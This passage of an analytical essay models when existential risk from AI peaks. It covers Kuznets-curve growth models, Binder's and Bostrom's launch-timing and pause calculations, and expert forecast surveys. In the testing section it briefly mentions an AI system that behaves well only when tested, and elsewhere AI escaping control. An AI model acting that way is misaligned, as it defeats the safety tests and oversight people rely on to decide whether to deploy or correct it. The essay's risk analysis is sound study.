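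| 2 | stays constant | infinite | 63% |

For every k below 2, the hazard is highest on the first day and then declines. When k is 1.5, catastrophe is still certain eventually even though the hazard has already peaked, so passing a peak doesn't guarantee safety. The last column matters more for decisions today. The results over a century don't change sharply as k rises past 1, even though the chance of surviving forever drops to zero.

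This is a mathematical version of the pacing problem, in which parliaments keep passing laws and regulators keep learning, but neither speeds up when technology does. In the first illustration, doubling the speed of both danger and capacity moves the peak from year 10 to about year 5 and leaves its height at 2.7 times the starting hazard. If only danger speeds up, the peak comes in year 6 and reaches 4.8 times the starting hazard.

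### The existential risk Kuznets curve

A fixed timetable also doesn't explain why safety policy would improve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it improves because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Economists use the term Kuznets curve for a problem that gets worse as a country develops and then gets better, as pollution often has. In an "existential risk Kuznets curve", existential risk would likewise rise and then fall.

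In this version, A is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the share of it they actually consume. They give up the rest through safety spending and bans on risky production. So consumption is A × x, and

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1, and α greater than 0.

The simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that does both consumes as much as before and faces half the hazard. If β were no greater than α, people could never reduce the hazard this way, and avoiding catastrophe would require consumption to fall towards zero.

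Whether people give up consumption for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1.5, someone who consumes twice as much values an additional dollar about 65 percent less. They also have more to lose, because their future is worth more to them. A society therefore sets x at 1 and accepts the growing hazard while it is poor, then starts giving up consumption to reduce the hazard once it is rich. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". Long-run survival requires γ above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow.

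The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75. The hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year and peaks around year 100, or about 2049. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. The peak date isn't a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters partly to place the turning point around then and make the graph easy to read.

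The shape of the curve is more informative than the date of its peak. Someone who knew exactly when this risk would peak would still know very little about when the catastrophe was most likely to happen. The hazard grows by 2 percent a year before the peak but eventually shrinks by only 0.4 percent a year afterwards, so halving it takes about 170 years. Adding up the yearly hazards, less than a tenth of the cumulative risk from today onwards comes before the peak.

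Speed also matters little here, since jumping ten years ahead along the whole path raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain compared with the uncertainty about the curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also try a hazard function based on redundant safeguards that fail independently. With the same γ and growth rate, the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year, halving about every 70 years. In another variant, safety spending climbs for decades while the hazard is still rising, so growing safety budgets don't show that a peak is near.

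These timescales suit AI poorly. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader asked why the graphs cover hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100. The difference matters because the wealth effect works through decades of ordinary economic growth. If AI becomes dangerous within ten years, 2 percent annual growth will have made people at most about 22 percent richer by then.

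Risk also fails to decline if nobody uses their greater wealth to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI in which no one mitigates the risk. In one version, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth in consumption raises it by a constant amount each year. In another, it rises towards a ceiling and levels off.

### Risk from the transition itself

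So far the danger has been a state risk, which comes from having a technology, rather than a transition risk, which comes from developing one. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on an effective altruism forum, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the distinction and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. The first activation of an AI system that might escape control is closer to a transition risk. AI also creates state risks, such as a widely available model that helps people make weapons.

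Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk by multiplying the hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, each experiment is equally dangerous whether it happens alone or alongside others. Cumulative risk then doesn't depend on speed, because the same experiments take place either way. The economist Charles Jones models technological risk this way, as a game of Russian roulette in which the risk depends on how many times people pull the trigger. If ζ is 2 and policy doesn't change, going twice as fast doubles the cumulative risk from developing the same set of technologies.

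Risky AI training programmes could easily be more dangerous when run at the same time than when run one after another. A company that runs one programme at a time can learn from the first before starting the second, and the same inspectors can check both. If ten companies run theirs at once, there is less time to learn and the inspectors have to cover ten sites at the same time.

Optimal policy can reverse the result. With ζ still at 2 and the simulation's values for β and γ, briefly doubling the speed cuts the risk per technology by about a third once safety spending has begun, because the planner responds to the greater danger with much stricter rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that safety measures cover every experiment at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses roughly does this, but protective equipment has to be bought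 again for each laboratory.

When both kinds of risk are present, an intermediate speed is usually safest. Suppose that at today's speed a set of technologies carries 20 points of state risk and 5 points of transition risk, and that each doubling of speed halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk. Total risk is 25 points now and reaches its minimum of 20 at twice today's speed. If the two starting figures were swapped, the minimum would still be 20, but at half today's speed.

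Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 revision of the paper concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage that 2PM quotes from the revision, this rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk, which rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course. But this doesn't show that the safest speed is higher than the current one, so someone who thinks AI development is mostly transition risk can accept the model and still want to slow down.

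### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is passing through one unusually dangerous period, after which it will be safe. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord all defended some version of it. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that they mostly assert it rather than argue for it. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, described in detail in Harris's *Summary* (2023), takes the hypothesis to mean fewer than 50 centuries of high risk followed by less than 1 percent risk per century.

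The expected length of the future depends heavily on how far risk later falls. At a constant 20 percent risk per century, the expected future is only 4 centuries long. If the risk were 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, the expected future would be 800 centuries long. So anyone who believes that risk is high and that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly valuable needs a reason to expect the risk to fall very far and stay low.

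Thorstad considers three reasons to think risk will fall. Humanity may grow wiser, but he doubts that governments will become much more patient than their voters. People may settle other planets, but that would help little against engineered diseases or misaligned AI. He thinks the third reason, the Kuznets curve, is the best but still rejects it. In the 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's model, consumption drives the risk, whereas the worst real dangers seem to come from technology. The model also assumes that safety work will succeed if enough of it is done. Even if the model is right about what behaviour is optimal, real societies may not behave that way.

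Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely accept the complaint about the hypothesis, which they describe in slides for a January 2025 conference as "defended surprisingly little, for its importance". They offer their new model as the missing defence and believe it withstands Thorstad's criticism of the old one. The new model does deal with his first objection, because the hazard now rises with technology itself unless policy changes.

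Thorstad's second objection still applies in a different form. Because x is consumption divided by A, the hazard formula can also be written as constant × A^(α−β) × consumption^β. With β greater than α, better technology makes the world safer at any fixed level of consumption. The model assumes this, and it is close to what he doubts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show in an appendix that the curve appears under many other hazard functions, but safety still has to be cheap enough in each of them. Aschenbrenner had already conceded in his first draft that averting a catastrophe may be impossible under some conditions.

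Thorstad's paper mentions only in a footnote that advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing other risks. A commenter on Harris's summary complained that this is the main reason most believers in a time of perils hold that view. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked what could plausibly cause a 10 percent risk every century forever, once people had invented nearly everything and could defend against all of it. A third commenter had described one possibility a few days earlier, that AI systems much cleverer than people might escape control in any century. Growth economics can't settle which of these two commenters is right, and whether existential risk from AI has a peak may depend on the answer.

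### A planner who already has the capacity

Thorstad's remaining objection, that real societies don't behave optimally, is the most serious one for using the curve to predict when governance will be ready. In the model, a single planner knows how dangerous each technology is, chooses x for the entire world and sees the choice take effect at once. A real planner would need accurate tests, legal authority, enforcement and agreement between countries, which together make up nearly all of governance capacity. The Kuznets curve may explain why people would come to want more safety, but it can't show that they will be able to get it, because the model assumes they can.

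Actual spending suggests that no one is acting as the model's planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut existential risk in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Spending about 0.06 percent of world consumption would thus reduce risk by 5 percent, roughly forty times the effect that the simulation's β would give. The underlying risk figures are educated guesses. But if the estimate is even roughly right, safety is cheap for what it achieves, and governments aren't paying for it. Ord put spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million a year in 2020, compared with the $40 billion a year in the estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure is far too low, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and work that also serves other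 purposes.

One reason for underspending is that a safer world benefits everyone, including countries that paid nothing. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, part of a series of forum posts on the paper, notes that this makes an optimal allocation unlikely even for people who care little about the distant future. If ten equal countries replace the planner and each ignores the harm its risks do to the other nine, a rough calculation using the paper's formulas and simulation parameters puts the peak in risk nearly 80 years later and almost five times as high. The chance of survival falls from 65 percent to about 10 percent.

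Governments may also respond later than the planner would, and this delay does more harm the faster the hazard is growing. If they respond five years late and the hazard grows by 2 percent a year, as in the simulation, it is about 10 percent higher by the time they act. At 30 percent a year, it is 4.5 times as high.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that policy failure can weaken or overturn their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting for a slowdown to reduce cumulative risk. They also say that the paper does not argue against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers cumulative risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

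The kind of failure matters as much as its severity. The ten selfish countries spend far too little, but they spend more as they grow richer, so faster progress across the board would still lower their cumulative state risk. Faster progress becomes dangerous under the fixed timetable. Real governance capacity depends partly on wealth and partly on timetables. A richer government can hire more inspectors and buy better monitoring tools, but it can't easily hurry an election, a supreme court case or the years that two rival powers may need before they trust each other's inspections.

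## Mathematical models of how long to delay advanced AI

A society can keep making a dangerous technology safer as it grows richer, but it may get only one attempt at launching a superintelligence. Some writers therefore model the launch as a single gamble and try to find the best date for it. The longer people wait, the more safety research improves the odds, but other dangers continue in the meantime.

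### When waiting stops paying

The simplest model is Binder's (2021), which Bostrom calls minimalist in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It weighs the one-off risk of launching advanced AI against the background hazard, the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. Binder assumes that a safe launch permanently ends all these other risks and that an unsafe one ends humanity.

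Let P be the chance that a launch at a given time would be safe, and S the chance that the world lasts until then. The chance of success is S × P. Since S shrinks at the background hazard rate h,

growth rate of (S × P) = growth rate of P − h.

Waiting helps as long as P grows faster than h. People should launch when the yearly growth rate of P has fallen to h.

In an example with invented numbers, the launch risk starts at 10 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, so P = 1 − 0.1e^(−0.1t). The best delay is then 10 × ln(0.1 × (0.1 + h)/h) years, or zero if that is negative.

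| Background hazard per year | Best delay | Launch risk by then | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23 years | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.5% | 7 years | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| Above about 1.1% | none | 10% | 10% |

The cut-off is 1.1 percent because the first year of waiting reduces launch risk by about 1 percentage point, which raises the chance of safety from 90 to about 91 percent, a relative increase of about 1.1 percent. If the yearly risk from other dangers is higher than that, waiting adds more risk than it removes.

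Nobody knows the background hazard. In a similar model, GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used a poll from a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Spreading the other 14 points over 2015 to 2100 gives a hazard of roughly 0.18 percent a year, which makes the best delay in the example above between 17 and 18 years. An informal poll is weak evidence, but I'm not sure any other figure is much better.

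The rule also shows why rivals might launch too soon. A government that fears defeat by an enemy may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it puts its chance of being destroyed at 1 percent a year, its best delay is about one year, when launching would still carry a 9 percent risk for everyone.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's paper applies similar reasoning to a different goal, giving people already alive as much good life as possible. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves future generations out of the calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. So he compares launching it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

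In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. After a successful launch, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, and could expect another 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, it would be 33 percent.

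That model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. If it also lets people wait for safety research, the calculation becomes almost the same as Binder's, except that the background hazard is the ordinary death rate. For people with an average of 40 years left to live, that rate is 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the 0.1 percent in the first row of the earlier table.

The table below gives some optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, which isn't from the paper, applies Binder's rule to the same launch risks, assuming a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

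| Launch risk now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay for people alive today (Bostrom) | Best delay for humanity's survival (Binder's rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 170 years |

In the bottom row, waiting a year cuts the launch risk from 50 to 49.5 percent, which raises the chance of success by about 1 percent in relative terms. The wait is worthwhile if its only downside is a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, but not if 2.5 percent of the people who could benefit die in the meantime. Two people who agree on every fact in this row could therefore differ by 170 years on when to launch.

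Bostrom then adds, in turn, a 3 percent yearly discount on future life, a post-launch life twice as good as the present one, and an aversion to gambling with one's remaining years. With a launch risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay goes from 9.4 years to 11.3, then 6.7, then 8.4. He says such changes don't overturn the basic result, which seems fair for this case. But when the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years, so these figures don't offer much guidance to anyone who expects slow safety progress.

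When the model includes all three additions and assumes an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, even waiting until the recommended launch date leaves about a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

### Early and late pauses

Bostrom expects safety research to go faster once AGI exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop methods they hope will still work on AGI. Afterwards they can examine the AGI itself, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would slow again.

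In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the launch risk by 5 percent a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years (about three and a half months), 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent from then on. The best pause once AGI is available is about 9 months if the risk today is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent.

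In the middle case, a 1.3-year pause removes roughly seven times as much risk if it begins when AGI arrives as it would if it began now. The launch risk is 50 percent today and falls to 39 percent by the time AGI arrives. Pausing for 1.3 years at that point lowers it to 20 percent, and another five years would lower it only to 16 percent. If people instead paused AI development for 1.3 years now and launched AGI as soon as it was ready, the risk at launch would be about 36 percent.

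Bostrom also lets the planner speed up the years before AGI. In the same case, the best plan skips all five years and still pauses for 1.3 years at the end, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By the same arithmetic, skipping those years raises the risk at launch from 20 to 26 percent, because the world loses five years of ordinary safety work. For people alive today, getting a cure for ageing five years sooner makes up for the extra danger, but someone who wants humanity to survive would need a much better reason to hurry.

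### Letting test results set the date

A fixed pause makes sense only if people know roughly how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also models a case where they don't, in which the launch risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, and a system with risk r fails the test with probability r.

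Suppose a system is equally likely to have a launch risk of 5 or 80 percent, for an average of 42.5 percent. If it passes one test, the chance that it is the dangerous kind falls from 50 to 17 percent, and the average risk falls to 18 percent. But if the two possible risks are 10 and 20 percent, passing hardly changes the odds. Tests of this kind can expose a terrible system but can't distinguish a fairly dangerous one from a safer one.

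Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. In the scenario with AGI five years away, it raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. If AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people can launch a system sooner if it keeps passing tests, but raises the average risk at launch from 15 to 17 percent.

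These gains require tests whose results reflect the real danger. A system that behaves well only when tested could pass every time. Bostrom adds that decision-makers must be willing and able to change their plans in response to the results. A company that has promised investors a launch date might not be willing or able to delay.

### When another risk peaks during the wait

Delaying superintelligence could prolong a period in which less advanced AI is already dangerous. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and AI-driven tensions that start a major war. If the death rate doubled when AGI became available, the 9-month pause in his five-year scenario would shrink to less than 4 months.

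The order in which AI risks peak therefore affects how long to wait. In the earlier example of Binder's rule, the best delay was 23 years. If a peak in misuse raises the background hazard in that example to 2 percent a year from year 5 to year 10, launching in year 5, just before the peak, carries a total risk of about 6.5 percent, compared with about 12 percent for waiting until year 23.

If governments used better defences to keep the misuse hazard below about 0.8 percent a year during those five years, it would again be best to wait until year 23. Being able to deal with an earlier risk can therefore give governments time to deal with a later one. A government that can't protect its hospitals and power stations may feel it has to gamble on superintelligence to protect them.

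### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to Bostrom's restriction to people alive today. He also complains that Bostrom's paper mostly counts people's well-being and ignores what they want. He expects most people to reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic: promoting the bold claim that the world should hurry, then retreating when challenged to the modest claim that hurrying follows from one narrow moral view.

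Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where commenters made similar objections. He replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. One commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. I think the commenter is right, and the model shows how much the difference matters.

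Another commenter proposed a test in which people would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, that sacrifice roughly doubles the delay given by Bostrom's simple formula, from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and lowers the launch risk from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

Bostrom considers people's love for their children, who would benefit from a longer wait. He answers that people also love their parents, who need a cure sooner, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. This argument works only for relatives who are already alive.

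Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. People would have good reason to disagree about the launch date. With the same 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, someone with 8 years left would gain most from an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left would do best to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose, but that doesn't mean they would agree to risk everyone else's lives.

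Some commenters also asked why the paper says little about other ways to extend life. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, though progress so far has been slow. His tables support the first point, since the 1.3-year pause would become 6.3 years if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI became available.

### Where the rates of safety progress come from

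Bostrom chooses a range of rates at which safety research might reduce the risk of a launch, rather than measuring them, and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. That is reasonable for showing the general pattern, but the case for a late pause depends on a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives.

Suppose the burst of safety progress never comes, and a system that arrives with a 39 percent launch risk gets only 2 percent safer each year. Under Bostrom's simple formula, people alive today would do best not to pause at all. In this model, slow safety progress is a reason to go ahead, although it would make most people want to stop.

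The formula also assumes that the launch risk only falls with time. But companies might use the wait to build more capable systems, which could be harder to control. In that case, delaying the launch of AI would not remove the need to limit how powerful unreleased systems become.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers when to stop using AI instead of when to start. As Bostrom describes it, a planner runs AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

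A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level. One more year of AI adds 0.1 years of consumption but brings an expected loss of 0.01v, so the planner continues with AI until v reaches 10.

If v starts at 6 and the value of consumption grows logarithmically, v rises by 0.1 each year and reaches 10 after 40 years. The planner then stops, having accepted a 33 percent chance of extinction to make people about 55 times richer. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (γ = 2 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model), v reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, and the accepted risk is about 4 percent.

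Bostrom reports that Jones's planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does when people are already rich. Jones's result therefore supports part of Bostrom's argument, since in both the prospect of longer lives is the main reason to accept the risk.

The two models suit different risks. Loss of control is closer to the single launch in Bostrom's model, because people may be unable to reverse it. Jones's model fits a risk that lasts only as long as people use the technology. Misuse of AI would fit Jones's model only if governments could withdraw the dangerous systems, which they cannot do with open-weight models.

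### What a well-timed pause requires

Bostrom warns that a pause could easily go wrong. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work could move to secret programmes or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI development from companies to armies, with less public oversight. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerous amount of surveillance, and a temporary pause could become permanent if each new set of leaders found a reason to wait longer.

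Progress in hardware and algorithms could also continue while companies paused training new models. At the growth rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective computing power would increase about 23-fold during a 1.3-year pause, and companies could use all of it when they resumed. If the pause also froze spending and algorithms, so that only the price of computing power kept falling, the increase would be about 1.7-fold. A rule that covers only training runs might therefore do little more than postpone a sudden jump.

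Bostrom finds it most attractive for a leading company to pause by giving up some of its lead over competitors. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which might be long enough for the first burst of safety research in his scenario but not for the remaining year of the pause.

A longer pause would require rival companies, and probably rival countries, to stop together. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Officials would need to recognise when AI had reached the critical stage, which is hard if the evidence is inside a company. They would also need the authority to halt work within weeks, and agreed conditions for starting again. If a government began drafting the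 law only when AGI arrived, the 1.3 years would probably be over before the law took effect.

A problem with the advice to hurry towards AGI and pause at the end is that hurrying leaves less time to make the pause possible. The table uses Bostrom's five-year scenario with an initial risk of 50 percent. It adds an invented case in which development is slower and AGI arrives after ten years.

| Plan | Launch risk | Chance that an average person alive today lives to see a safe launch |
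|---|---|---|
| AGI in 5 years, then a 1.3-year pause | 20% | 68% |
| AGI in 10 years, then a 1.3-year pause | 16% | 64% |
| AGI in 5 years, no pause | 39% | 54% |

The faster plan is better for people alive today if governments and companies can already carry out the pause. But if developing that ability takes ten years, the slower plan is better for them, even without counting future generations.

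## Expert forecasts of AI risks by date

A model of when to launch or delay AI needs an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Because there have been no AI catastrophes to base one on, researchers ask people who study AI or have a good forecasting record, and usually report the median answer. Those answers put most of the risk after 2030, but the estimated total risk depends heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

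### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The 277 who answered the second survey were 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people in industry (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

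The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that, before the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among members of the public. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

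The institute also asked when the event would happen. Assuming that it does happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' 62 percent chance that the event happens gives an overall chance of about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2044.

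The same numbers imply a rough hazard rate that averages about 3 percent a year until the end of 2031, about 5 percent from 2032 to 2035, and 4 percent from 2036 to 2050. The experts' answers therefore imply a slight peak in the early 2030s. However, the calculation combines medians from different questions and assumes that the timing question covered only events before 2051, so a difference of one percentage point could easily be an artifact of the method.

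### Whether governments act before the harm

Experts also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The published dates for harms assume that the harm will happen, but these dates don't assume that a restriction will. The table makes the two sets of dates comparable, and it assumes a constant hazard rate between the published harm figures.

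| By the end of | Chance of a major AI harm event | Chance that a government has restricted a release |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | about 7% | 25% |
| 2030 | about 13% | 50% |
| 2034 | about 27% | 75% |

Experts expect a government to act about 14 years before a harm event, once the published dates are corrected. The uncorrected dates, 2030 and 2035, are 5 years apart. The harm event could still come first. If the two events were independent, the chance of a harm event by 2034 with no earlier restriction would be roughly 15 percent.

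A government could act first and still not be ready. A single restriction by any of the three governments would settle the question, even if the model was minor and regulators allowed the next ten. The developer could also keep running the restricted system on its own computers, where loss of control might begin. A restriction also wouldn't help much if a power company badly installed a model that regulators had allowed, which is close to what forecasters most expect to go wrong.

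Forecasters who expected early action pointed out that the AI company Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model and that new EU enforcement powers would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected later action thought that companies' restraint would substitute for regulation and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a restriction. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released both models. The suspension would have counted if the question had covered restrictions on access at any stage.

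### Cybercrime, jobs and democracy

In the panel's forecasts, cybercrime losses don't peak within the period considered. Losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The institute asked for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

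| Year | Reported US cybercrime losses, slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects growth in reported losses to slow after 2028. Losses grew by about 27 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. In the rapid scenario, they keep growing at that rate between 2026 and 2028, then at about 12 percent a year until 2031. This slowdown would be consistent with defenders gradually catching up, although the experts argued in many of their written explanations that AI favours attackers. The figures cover only losses that victims report to one agency, so a single attack on a power grid might barely affect them.

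The panel's forecasts about work don't show a sharp economic peak either. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to make up about 7 percent of new hires at 15 large technology companies through 2040, down from 15 percent in 2019 and 2023. That would lastingly reduce opportunities for young workers in one industry rather than cause a wave of unemployment, and some forecasters attributed the drop to the wider economy instead of AI.

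One forecast relevant to governance capacity covers the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies only China and Russia as authoritarian, and the median expert expects the number to stay about the same through 2040. But if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian by then. An authoritarian government might be quite good at stopping a model's release, but it would be less likely to let independent inspectors check its AI programmes, and its citizens would find it harder to take back decisions it had handed over to AI.

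### From cumulative forecasts to yearly risk

Forecasters usually give the probability that something will happen by a certain date. These cumulative figures can only go up, so a peak isn't visible until someone converts them into yearly rates. If the probability is P₁ by one date and P₂ by another date n years later, the average hazard rate in between is

ln[(1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)] / n.

For small probabilities, this is roughly the increase divided by the number of years.

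The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to estimate the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The institute paid participants for persuading one another. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period.

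The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.01 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2.13 percent chance by 2100. The risk averages about 0.001 percent a year until 2030 and about 0.03 percent a year from 2030 to 2100, some 25 times as much. The table adds the 2050 forecasts, the answers of the tournament's AI experts, and the 2026 panel's answers to a question with the same 10 percent threshold.

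| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | Yearly rate 2031–2050 | Yearly rate 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

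In 2022 the AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups' answers imply that the yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050. The yearly risk also peaks in those years in the 2026 panel's slow-progress scenario. In its rapid-progress scenario, the yearly risk is about as high before 2030 as in the following two decades, then halves after 2050.

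The speed of AI progress therefore makes the most difference in the next few years. The institute's headline finding is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That ratio applies to 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve. Optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some panelists doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10 percent threshold, because smaller disasters would first frighten governments into imposing protective rules.

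The periods in the table are too long to show exactly when risk peaks. A hazard rate that rose until 2060 and then fell steeply could have the same average for 2051 to 2100 as one that declined steadily from 2050.

The rate in a forecast can also fall even if no forecaster expects the danger to fall. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI is a permanent danger, with a hazard of 0.78 percent a year from 2031, and a 95 percent chance that it is harmless. These assumptions reproduce the superforecasters' 2050 and 2100 figures almost exactly, although the hazard never falls in either case. The average hazard falls because each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI was harmless all along. These forecasts are therefore equally compatible with a peak in the 2030s or 2040s and with a state risk that never goes away.

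The levels are even less certain than the shape. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed to a side experiment in which members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, but the institute hadn't tested this. Even a much smaller effect would matter for a probability like 0.01 percent.

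Persuasion didn't narrow the disagreement either. Few participants changed their minds, despite the payments. One participant partly blamed the format, saying written comment threads were a poor place to discuss such complicated questions. Another recalled waiting so long for feedback that they no longer clearly remembered the details of the original forecast.

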